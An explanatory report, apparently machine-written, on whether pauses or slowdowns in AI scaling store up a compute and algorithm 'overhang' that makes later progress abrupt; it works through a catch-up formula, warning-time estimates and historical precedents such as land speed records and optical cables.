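# Which AI scaling stalls store up an overhang and make later progress abrupt

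## What a stall, an overhang and an abrupt resumption are

Companies make AI models more capable mainly by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power, more data and better methods than the last. The computing power behind the largest models has grown exponentially since the early 2010s. That growth could stop for reasons ranging from a fall in investment to an international ban. A *scaling stall* is a period of a year or more in which the capability of the most advanced ("frontier") models grows far more slowly than its earlier trend. How a stall ends matters for AI safety because researchers and governments learn about a dangerous ability largely by studying models that have a weak form of it, and a sudden jump leaves them little time to do so.

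Two stalls of equal length can end differently, depending on whether unused chips pile up in the meantime. If a treaty forbids larger training runs for two years while chip factories keep delivering, developers will have two years' worth of new chips that no large training run has used when the treaty lapses, and they might build a much stronger model within months. If the factories themselves stop for two years, developers will have only the chips they owned before and will have to wait for deliveries after production restarts.

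### The inputs to AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, names three drivers of frontier progress: compute, algorithms and data. *Compute* is the computing power of the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users or for research. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. The *compute stock*, which is all the AI chips installed at a given time, whatever their use, can grow at a different rate, because a developer can enlarge a training run by giving it a bigger share of existing chips. By one estimate in the report, a single company owns between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time, so no single run uses close to the whole stock.

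*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it in two ways, as the fall in training compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability on a fixed compute budget. The second measure is more useful for studying a stall because it indicates how far the frontier can move while compute stays fixed. Estimates of the pace vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a twofold to sixfold efficiency gain each year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Over a three-year stall, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold and a sixtyfold gain to 216,000-fold, so any estimate of how much a stall can store up depends heavily on the rate assumed.

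Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Compute, algorithms and data all depend on money and skilled people. The compute for one frontier training run costs roughly $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate that AI companies almost double their headcount each year and another that laboratory staff has grown by roughly 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT was released in 2022.

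*Effective compute* combines two of these inputs in one figure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Effective compute is the amount of raw compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates it for GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years apart. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, four years add a factor of about 80. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was therefore roughly what OpenAI would have achieved by keeping its 2019 methods and using 800,000 times the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Using the same threefold rate, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates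 that a model which needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

This multiplication may be too simple. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, and that only a minor share comes from methods that help equally at every size. If so, a method that researchers find while compute is flat may show little of its benefit until they can try it in a larger training run.

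### Four kinds of stall

In an *investment bust*, investors and companies cut their spending on AI, and developers stop paying for larger training runs. In a *compute freeze*, the compute stock stops growing because of a legal cap or a shortage of chips or power. In a *data shortage*, developers have spare chips and money but lack the training data or the method to build a better model with them. In a *pause*, rules forbid building stronger models, but the compute stock may keep growing.

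Three of the four appear in a scenario called "Progress stalls", which the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, drew up and the *International AI Safety Report* adopted. The causes it lists are diminishing returns from larger training runs, limits on access to compute or other critical inputs, a large drop in investment, and the absence of major algorithmic breakthroughs. A ban is not on the list. The scenario's historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A stall's *release* is the end of whatever caused it, whether sudden or gradual. A stall may never have a release, as with passenger aircraft, whose speed ran into practical limits.

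### What "overhang" means

"Overhang" has no settled definition. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers use the term in several ways and advises them to avoid it or define it every time. The sense that matters most for stalls comes from Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. Stein-Perlman defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable "if they wanted to and were allowed to", especially by using more training compute, so it can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute.

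In this report, an *overhang* is the gap between the best existing AI system and the best one that developers could build quickly from inputs of any kind already on hand. "Quickly" means within the months a training run takes, not the three to five years it takes to build a chip factory. "On hand" excludes chips nobody has made and methods nobody has found.

The treaty and the factory stoppage from the opening illustrate the definition. Suppose that during the treaty the largest training run developers could carry out grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year. After two years the unused chips add a factor of 25 and the new methods a factor of 9, for an overhang of 225 times in effective compute. After the factory stoppage the chips add nothing, so the overhang is at most a factor of 9. It is probably smaller, because no rule kept developers from using each new method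 as they found it.

An overhang can exist without a stall, for instance when a developer could double its largest training run tomorrow but prefers to wait. An overhang can also have no effect. Stein-Perlman points out that if a rule is stable and no laboratory can evade it, what laboratories would do without the rule doesn't matter.

Jeffrey Heninger defines overhang a little differently in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, as the difference between capability under a pause and what capability could be if the pause had never happened or were completely lifted. Those two benchmarks are the same only if developers can recover all the lost ground at once. Heninger also limits the term to interruptions from outside a technology, such as regulation or war, and treats a field's own technical difficulties as a separate concern. That would exclude the data shortage,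 which the wider definition includes because it counts idle chips regardless of why they are idle.

An older sense goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses "hardware overhang" in discussing how fast events would move once machines reach human level. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. The worry here is inference. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guesses that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies, so the first advanced system could become a large population almost at once. LessWrong's *computing overhang* is instead about new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

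"Compute overhang" is also used, less helpfully than in the older sense, to mean that hardware sufficient for human-level AI already exists. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports this as the most common answer among friends asked what the term meant, but dismisses it as empty. With arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough, so the statement is true or false only relative to a level of algorithmic progress. A reply defends a probabilistic version, arguing that it could matter a great deal strategically whether the field is one easily found insight away from human-level AI on a far smaller budget than today's largest runs. The same discussion also distinguishes an overhang before artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) from one after it, which is the room an AGI would have to improve its own design on the same compute.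 A stall on the way to AGI bears mostly on the overhang before it.

Bostrom has since moved towards the newer usage. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that a pause could backfire if hardware and algorithms keep advancing during it and lifting it then sets off "explosive advances". He is describing a stronger model, built from the stock of hardware and algorithms that grew during the pause.

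In its loosest sense, an overhang is any untapped potential. In a podcast summary by Tom Reed, for example, "product overhang" means the years society could spend learning to use existing models better even if all training stopped. Such gains may be large, but they don't advance the frontier of model capabilities.

### When a resumption is abrupt

When a three-year stall ends, growth may return to its old rate, leaving the frontier three years behind where it would have been. Or there may be *catch-up*, which is growth above the old rate until capability nears the level it would have had without the stall. Catch-up can be slow. At one and a half times the old rate, closing the three-year gap takes six years, and most people would experience that as a good period for the industry. An *abrupt resumption* is catch-up so fast that several years of progress at the old rate arrive within months.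 To close the three-year gap in six months, developers would need to make three and a half years of progress in half a year, which is seven times the old rate. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome somewhere between full catch-up and a return to the old rate, but does not claim to know where.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with 80 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months over roughly six years to 2025, when it was about 30 minutes. At that pace, a jump of three years' progress would multiply the length by about 35, to some 18 hours. A shorter doubling time would make a three-year jump much bigger, so the choice of the old rate matters as much as the length of the stall.

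Fast progress can also happen without a stall before it. Stein-Perlman sets aside cases where a rush of funding or a fall in the price of compute lets laboratories scale up suddenly, because no slowdown came first. In the historical data Heninger examined, accelerating growth preceded a discontinuity more often than a pause did.

AI Impacts measures jumps of this sort as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to deliver the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. In a worked example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year now stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it came in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least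 a hundred. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) counts ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers specifically looked for jumps, so these counts don't show how common jumps are.

By design, the subtraction keeps this measure from counting catch-up. If nothing happens for a hundred years and then all the progress expected in that time arrives at once, the measured discontinuity is zero. A three-year AI stall followed by an overnight return to the trend would also score zero. For stalls, it makes sense to keep the unit, years of earlier progress, but drop the subtraction. The return to trend then counts as three years of progress arriving at once, which is what a regulator would have to cope with.

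### Warning time

*Warning time* is the time between the first system that clearly shows a danger and the first that can cause the harm at scale. A stall can delay dangerous AI and still shorten the warning time.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from forecasters' judgement. Compute doubles every six months, whether or not the laboratory is training anything stronger. Suppose that the danger becomes plain at the capability level the laboratory reaches in month 12 at full speed, and that the final system can do the harm. The warning time is then 6 months. If the laboratory instead pauses for 12 months at the start and resumes with all the compute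 that has arrived in the meantime, Gan's formula puts the level where the danger becomes plain at month 19.0 and the final system at month 23.2. The pause delays the final system by about five months and shortens the warning time from 6 months to 4.2.

If the same 12-month pause starts at month 12, when the danger has just become clear, the final system arrives at month 27.3. Warning time is then more than 15 months, because it includes the pause.

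Late months may also be more useful for safety work than early ones. Stein-Perlman argues that they are, because researchers "near the end" have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. Bostrom makes the same assumption in several scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 5 or 10 per cent a year before AGI-capable systems exist and 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years afterwards. Bostrom chose these rates to explore the problem, and nobody has measured them.

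Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that catching up quickly after a pause adds risk. Part of the danger builds up with every month that a risky AI model is in operation, so a laboratory that crosses the upper levels faster runs that part of the risk for less time. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 per cent at full speed. This result assumes that the danger of each step forward does not grow faster than the speed of the steps. If it does, Gan notes, quicker catch-up could add risk.

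## The conditions under which a stored input produces a jump

People who worry about overhangs usually reason from what keeps improving during a stall. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives a typical version of the argument. While a rule blocks the largest training runs, chips and algorithms keep improving, so when the rule ends, the same money pays for a larger run with better methods. Companies also expect higher returns, so they spend more. The essay calls the result a "snapback", though it expects capability to recover only part of the lost ground.

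Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post on overhang describes two simplified models of progress after a pause. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and laboratories return to it as soon as nothing holds them back, so a pause has no lasting effect on capability. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause delays all later progress by three years. A company that is six months ahead of its rivals and pauses alone for six months would regain its lead under the first model and lose it permanently under the second. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests an intermediate case, in which progress may catch up gradually and in part.

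Where a given stall falls in that range depends on five premises:

1. Some input to AI progress keeps growing during the stall.
2. What piles up keeps its value until the release.
3. Developers can turn it into stronger models quickly.
4. The release is sudden and complete.
5. Developers lose little by skipping the models they would have built in between.

A jump needs all five. When one of them holds only in part, the jump is smaller or takes longer.

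### Whether an input keeps growing

Chip deliveries can continue under a ban on larger training runs because companies also buy chips to run the models they already have. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a survey of the AI industry, reports that installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that demand is growing faster than supply. Most of the new demand comes from AI agents that work for minutes or hours on a single request. Companies that earn money from these agents would have a reason to keep buying chips even if they could not train stronger models.

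*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, takes the opposite view, arguing that a pause would lower demand for every input at once. Companies would spend less on chip research, chip factories, AI research and supporting infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. The author would be much less surprised by a sharp rise after a pause that held back only one input while everything else continued at the same speed. Current demand for inference makes this objection weaker against a ban on training than it was in 2023, but the objection is still strong against an investment bust, which cuts spending on all the inputs together.

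AI progress also feeds its own inputs. Stein-Perlman lists several of these loops:

- Better models earn revenue, which pays for the next ones, and the promise of further gains attracts investment.
- AI tools speed up research.
- Capable models generate useful training data or help people produce it, for instance through conversations with chatbots.
- A laboratory at the frontier finds it easier to hire and keep researchers, and exciting systems draw more people into the field.

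Frightening abilities may slow progress by turning governments or the public against further development. On balance, Stein-Perlman thinks the loops speed progress up, so a stall deprives developers of inputs they would otherwise have had and makes full catch-up less realistic. The loops can partly continue during a stall, since a company barred from training a stronger model can still sell the current one and use it for research.

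Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute. They derive that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete must grow in proportion to compute. If they are right, a stall that slows compute also slows the discovery of new methods, so fewer pile up.

Stein-Perlman doubts that methods would accumulate faster than usual if researchers who can't scale up turned to algorithms. Staff who build larger training runs may not be very good at inventing algorithms, and the laboratories are probably not short of money for that work. A laboratory that could easily make faster algorithmic progress would presumably already be doing so.

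The size of the overhang from the two-year treaty in the previous section depends on this premise. The treaty stored a factor of 25 in unused chips and 9 in new methods, or 225 in effective compute, which is two years of progress at the old rate. If weaker demand cut the yearly growth of chips from fivefold to threefold, and that of algorithms from threefold to twofold, the overhang would be 9 × 4 = 36, or about 1.3 years of progress at the old rate.

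### Whether what piles up keeps its value

Chips age, and newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. Until recently most people in the industry expected an AI chip to be useful for three to five years, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling, but by the spring of 2026 they were climbing steeply, because customers wanted every chip they could get, old or new. Old chips hold their value when computing power is scarce, but it would not be scarce in a bust.

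If deliveries stop altogether, wear starts to matter. Suppose chips last four years and the stock was doubling every seven months until the last delivery. About 30 per cent of the stock is then more than a year old. Three years into the stoppage, that 30 per cent has worn out, and a year later so has the rest. So beyond some point, a longer stall stores less compute.

Skill can be lost during a long stall, even if the chips and published algorithms remain available. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* counts tooling for large training runs among the inputs to progress, along with having enough very able people in one place working on the same problem. If a company breaks up such a team during the stall, it will need time to assemble another.

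### How fast developers can convert it

An input's position in the supply chain largely determines how quickly developers can use it. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long each step takes. Renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Building an ordinary large data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. xAI was an exception, finishing its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

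A developer can redirect chips already running in a data centre to a training run within weeks or months. Chips in a warehouse still need a building and electricity. Money that investors held back during a stall still has to be spent on chips, a building and electricity.

When customers are using every installed chip, though, a developer that wants a much larger training run has to take capacity away from them. Developers do have some room to reallocate chips. Epoch AI expects that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total stock grew more slowly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts the final training run at only about 10 per cent of a company's compute for research and development. In principle, a company could make its final run ten times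 larger by diverting every other research chip to it, but it would have to give up the experiments that produce its next methods.

Some work also has to happen in order. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that many inputs have long chains of dependent steps, so using up a large part of an overhang after a pause might take nearly as long as making the same progress without the pause. It treats the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence that some bottleneck would remain. That judgement is about 2023 and doesn't include an estimate of how long the chains are.

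Investors may be slow too. Stein-Perlman describes one extreme in which money turns efficiently into compute and capability depends on compute alone, and another in which spending on runs far larger than any before brings almost no benefit. Epoch AI expects investors to act as if they did not know which extreme is closer to the truth. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, so they would rather pay for tenfold steps and look at the returns after each. The end of a stall does not remove that uncertainty. If investors still insist on tenfold steps, developers need three rounds of building, training and selling to grow a thousandfold.

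### Whether the release is sudden and complete

A rule can end overnight. Stein-Perlman names several ways: it expires without renewal, a condition for ending it is met, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it, perhaps out of fear that a foreign rival is pulling ahead. He considers a sudden end plausible but "far from inevitable". Other stalls naturally end gradually. For example, when chip factories restart, deliveries arrive over years.

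Gradual release can spread the catch-up over a long period. In the treaty example, the largest feasible training run is 25 times the legal limit after two years. Suppose the government then raises the limit tenfold a year while the largest feasible run keeps growing fivefold a year. The gap halves each year and closes in about 4.6 years. Throughout that time, training compute grows faster than it did before the treaty, but no single model uses up the whole overhang.

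*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that rise over time and taxes on the compute that companies use for research. A tax loosens by itself because companies will pay more as the gains from a larger run increase. The drawback is that it restrains them less over time.

The same essay points out that a growing overhang threatens the rule. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and whoever breaks it first makes a bigger leap. An uncontrolled end to the pause therefore becomes more likely as the pause lengthens and chips pile up. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 post on preparations for slowing the frontier, lists among its open questions whether such a plan must also limit chip accumulation.

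### What developers lose by skipping the models in between

Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker a model would be if it were trained with 10^28 arithmetic operations today rather than a few years later. At the speed and utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for an H100, a two-month run of that size would need more than six million of them, and the chipmaker TSMC produced one to two million in 2024. The thought experiment ignores this shortage to isolate the effect of everything except compute. If the two models would be almost equally good, compute is nearly all that matters, and developers who have stored enough of it can jump straight to the later model.

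Stein-Perlman asks the same about a run of GPT-4's size in 2018. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, methods four or five years older would have needed 80 to 240 times as much compute for the same result, so the 2018 model would have been far weaker than GPT-4. But this doesn't settle what happens in a stall, because researchers can keep looking for better methods while the largest runs stay the same size. The outcome depends on how many of those methods they can find without larger runs.

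Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the same laboratory did one of 10^27 a year earlier, but does not know how much better. Some improvements also appear, or become worthwhile, only at larger scale. Epoch AI similarly argues that it is useful to see how well an algorithm scales before paying for a run many times larger.

If researchers in the treaty example can find only half of the algorithmic gain, measured in orders of magnitude, without larger runs, the algorithmic factor falls from 9 to 3. The overhang then falls from 225 to 75, which is about 1.6 years of progress. Most of the jump remains because most of it comes from chips in this example. In a compute freeze, only new methods can accumulate, so the same assumption cuts the overhang from 9 to 3.

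### A formula for partial catch-up

Gan's model, which the previous section used to work out warning times, shows how much ground a laboratory recovers when compute is the input that keeps growing. Capability, F, climbs from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outdoes top human experts. It rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the laboratory's compute, and x is the share it uses to make its models more capable (one half in Gan's scenario). φ(F) is research productivity when the laboratory's best model is at level F. It rises tenfold over the climb because better models do more of the research. The exponent ε determines how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed.

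Compute grows at a constant rate G, so the factor (x × K)^ε grows at the rate γ = ε × G. If ε = 1/2 and compute doubles every six months, this factor doubles every twelve months.

Dividing both sides by φ(F) separates capability from time. The left side then depends only on the levels the laboratory crosses, so getting from one level to another takes a fixed amount of research effort, whatever the date. The effort the laboratory can supply each month is proportional to e^(γt), and the total by month t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. A pause that starts in month z and lasts δ months removes the effort of those months:

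C = e^(γ(z + δ)) − e^(γz)

The laboratory must make up C before it reaches any later level. If it would have reached that level in month t₀ at full speed, it now does so in month tₚ, where

e^(γtₚ) = e^(γt₀) + C

In Gan's scenario, the climb takes 18 months at full speed. With γ as above, e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12), which is 2^1.5, or 2.83, at the final level. A 12-month pause at the start gives C = 2 − 1 = 1, so the final system arrives when 2^(tₚ/12) = 3.83, at month 23.2. This delay of 5.2 months agrees with the figure in Gan's paper. After the restart, the climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18.

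So the laboratory recovers 6.8 of the 12 months. It restarts with four times the compute it had when it stopped, and at first it moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause. This advantage shrinks to about 1.35 times by the end of the climb, because without the pause the laboratory would also have had more compute by the time it reached the higher levels. The average over the whole climb is 1.6 times, well short of an abrupt resumption.

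The result depends on how fast compute grows. Gan's six-month doubling time is based on the compute used to train individual models since the early 2010s, which grew partly because training received a larger share of the chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that world AI capacity doubles every seven months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's own compute stock grew about 2.2-fold a year, doubling about every 10.5 months. The following table applies Gan's formula to these rates and to two slower cases, keeping the full-speed climb at 18 months and the pause at 12.

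| Growth of compute | Climb after restart (months) | Final system late by (months) | Months recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 11.2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 11.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 13.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 15.4 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| No growth | 18.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

If compute does not grow, there is no catch-up, and a 12-month pause delays all later progress by a year, as in Stein-Perlman's model of resumption at the old rate. As compute growth becomes extremely fast, the delay approaches zero, and the laboratory returns to the path it would have followed without the pause. Both models are limits of the same formula. A weaker response of research to compute has the same effect as slower compute growth, because ε and G enter the formula only as a product. Halving ε to one quarter would give a delay of about 7.6 months, the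 same as lengthening the doubling time from 6 to 12 months.

The timing and length of the pause also matter. If the pause starts in month 12 of the climb, the final system is 9.3 months late. By then each month of research is worth more, so the laboratory forgoes twice as much effort and has fewer levels left to make it up. Longer pauses make the restart faster. After a 24-month pause at the start, the climb takes 6.5 months. After a 36-month pause it takes 3.6 months, five times the full-speed rate, which begins to look abrupt. The final system still arrives 12.5 and 21.6 months late, respectively.

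Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds a similar effect when countries agree to pause. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years of compliance, and these times hardly change when the full-speed climb takes 36 months instead of 18.

### What the formula leaves out

In Gan's model, only compute accumulates during the pause. The model leaves out methods developed elsewhere in the field in that time, which would make the restart faster. It also assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. If a pause lowers demand for chips, the slower rows of the table are the better guide.

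In the model, stored compute speeds up research, but the laboratory still has to pass through every level of capability. A real developer with four times the chips could also train one much larger model directly, and the experiment with 10^28 operations tests how well that would work. On the other hand, the formula sets no minimum time for any step. After a five-year pause it predicts a climb of about one month, which is shorter than a single large training run, so it overstates the speed of recovery after long pauses.

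The model assumes a sudden and complete release, in which the laboratory puts half of its compute back into capability research on the day the pause ends. Gan shows that after a year's pause the laboratory could instead repeat the original 18-month path exactly with one eighth of its compute, and use the rest for customers or safety research. A rule that limited the research share after a pause could therefore prevent the catch-up even with the chips available. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and it includes no rival whose progress might push the laboratory to go faster.

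The tenfold gain in research productivity, like the 18 months, is an assumption Gan chose for illustration. It doesn't affect how long a pause delays the final system, because it speeds up the climb with or without a pause and the full-speed length stays at 18 months. The delay does depend on the length of the climb. If the climb took 36 months at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end by only 2.0 months, because the laboratory would have much longer to make up the lost effort.

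No developer has stopped for a year and restarted with four times the chips, so nobody has tested the formula. Stein-Perlman also doubts that history offers a close analogue, meaning a technology with an input like training compute that grew steadily until an outside event interrupted it.

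## What happened when other technologies were interrupted

If inputs that pile up during a stall often produce jumps, other technologies should have jumped after their own interruptions. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger published a search for such cases at AI Impacts and found none. To count, an outside event, such as a war or a ban, had to halt a technology while its most important input kept improving, and the technology then had to grow unusually fast until it was back on its old trend.

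He drew on two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record a technology's average cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress adds 21 case studies, on subjects from bridge spans to chess programs, and most of these follow the best performance achieved to date. He looked at several hundred graphs. When one showed a pause and then a rapid return to trend, he checked whether something external had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

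AI Impacts was looking for jumps when it compiled its case studies, which should, if anything, have made an overhang easier to find. A bigger weakness is that outside interruptions are rare, and Heninger does not count how many of his graphs contain one. One partial overhang among five interruptions would suggest that overhangs are much more common than one among two hundred would.

### Land speed records

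The land speed record is the only partial match. Drivers raised it by about 14 miles per hour (mph) a year between 1922 and August 1939, when John Cobb reached 370 mph. The Second World War then turned industry to other work. Cobb set a new record of 394 mph in 1947, and nobody beat it until 1963, when Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 mph. By the end of 1965 Breedlove had reached 601 mph.

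Engines had improved in the meantime. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but according to Heninger private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Once drivers had them, the land speed record rose much faster. AI Impacts (2019) calculates in its case study of the record that the rate of progress went from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car of the series to 164 mph a year just after it. Between 2 and 27 October 1964, drivers of rival jet cars raised the record from 413 to 537 mph, a gain that would have taken nine years at the pre-war rate.

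This meets the definition of an abrupt resumption, but the drivers closed only about two thirds of the gap to the pre-war trend, which would have put the record at about 730 mph in late 1965. After that the record barely moved for almost two decades.

The case also shows that a stored input can lie unused for years. Most of the delay came after the war ended in 1945, when the armed forces had priority for the engines and few people were spending money on record attempts. Even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suggests that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and growth would have been smoother. Frontier AI attracts far more money, so developers would be unlikely to leave a useful input unused for years unless a rule stopped them from using it.

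Having the engine wasn't enough, either. Breedlove's first jet car, which used an engine from a fighter aircraft, was so hard to handle in its 1962 trials that the attempt failed. He added a stabiliser and a steerable front wheel before trying again.

The same series has an earlier flat stretch, from about 1909 to 1922. Growth was similar before and after it, with no catch-up. Several record cars of the 1920s ran on aircraft engines, including the Liberty engine built for the First World War. So drivers had a better input after that interruption too, but the record went back to rising at its old rate.

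### Optical cables and particle accelerators

The graph that looks most like an overhang shows the performance of optical cables, which carry data as pulses of light through glass fibre. The usual measure multiplies a cable's data rate by the distance the signal travels before a device has to regenerate it. This product doubled about once a year from 1975 to 2000. Heninger describes the trend as a chain of S-curves, one for each generation of cable design. Within each generation, progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as engineers run out of ways to improve the design.

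Most generations needed one big change. The fourth needed three at the same time, and so it arrived late and brought faster growth than the others:

- optical amplifiers, which boost the light without first turning it into an electrical signal;
- a way of correcting the spreading of light pulses over long distances;
- a technique for sending many signals through the same fibre at different wavelengths.

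Performance then returned to the old trend line and stayed on it for at least another decade, through the fifth and sixth generations.

Some of the technology for fibre-optic communications had existed for years. Television companies already sent several channels at different radio frequencies, and by 1979 researchers had reduced the loss of light in glass fibre close to its physical minimum. *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry* traces one fibre amplifier back to 1964, but it needed a flashlamp for power and did not catch on. Engineers turned to fibre amplifiers after David Payne demonstrated a better kind in 1987.

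The catch-up still took years. Nine years passed between Payne's amplifier and the first experiments that sent a trillion bits a second through one fibre. Laboratories raised the capacity of a single fibre about 400-fold in the six years to 1996, which would have taken between eight and nine years at one doubling a year. The product of capacity and distance must have risen even faster, because amplifiers also lengthened the distance.

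Particle accelerators, which collide particles at high energy, went through three S-curves between about 1930 and 2010. Each time, gains from the existing design shrank until a new design restored fast growth. A new design usually needs several rounds of building to deliver its full benefit, and the first versions gain less than later ones.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either technology. That is weak evidence of a smooth recovery, because its measure does not count catch-up.

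### Stalls from outside and stalls from within

Heninger excludes cables and accelerators because he wanted to know what would happen after a ban on AI, and their pauses had internal causes. For the broader question of how stalls of all kinds end, though, they are the closest precedents for a data shortage. The slow period in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) from 2023 to 2025 may have been a stall of this sort.

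When a technology stalls because a method is missing, engineers keep working on the obstacle and collect partial solutions, which all become useful once the last one is found. Under a ban on large AI training runs, by contrast, developers can test new methods only on small runs, so they are likely to stockpile mainly chips.

Stalls caused by a missing method and stalls caused by a ban also end differently. A missing-method stall may end with little notice, because nobody can schedule a discovery or phase it in by law. But the new method is immature when it arrives, and the history of accelerators and cables suggests that people need years to get the most out of it. A government can choose when to lift a ban, but by then developers already have a method that works, and they could scale it up quickly if the chips are ready.

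The historical evidence for catch-up is stronger when a technology stalled for lack of a method than when it was banned, but this doesn't mean AI would recover more slowly from a ban. The evidence for catch-up after a missing method is also a little weaker than it looks, because the trend line for cables runs through several S-curves. Each new generation has to climb back towards the line, or the line would have a different slope.

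### Prohibition, nuclear power and a naval treaty

Prohibition is a rare case of a ban that ended completely. The United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920 and legalised them again in 1933. Industrial methods improved a great deal during the ban, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol at scale, so American producers might have restarted with far lower costs. Heninger could not find cost figures that cover both sides of the ban. He instead uses a 1991 study of consumption, which was lower after Prohibition than before it, to infer that the cost of alcohol probably did not fall sharply. Consumption is only a rough guide to cost, because it also depends on taxes, incomes and habits that 13 years of Prohibition may have changed.

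American nuclear reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power argue that more reasonable rules could cut construction costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Heninger points out that a full catch-up to the 1960s trend would mean a fall of about a million-fold, which nobody expects. But his trend line rests on data from 1963 to 1966, and he doubts that costs would have followed it for long. The cost of steel and concrete alone rules out a million-fold fall. Governments have not lifted the rules, so we have only people's expectations of what would happen. If governments did lift them, the industry would first have to train workers and rebuild its supply chains.

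Readers of the study suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case to examine. The treaty more or less stopped its members from building new battleship fleets until it lapsed in 1936. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, and the US Navy built huge numbers of aircraft carriers during the Second World War. When Heninger looked into it, total tonnage figures seemed to show catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. He came to distrust the figures because some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. He also thinks that the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation.

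Countries often abandon arms limits because they feel threatened, and then they spend heavily. If a treaty pausing AI ended that way, developers would have both stored chips and new money, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

### Why overhangs may be rare
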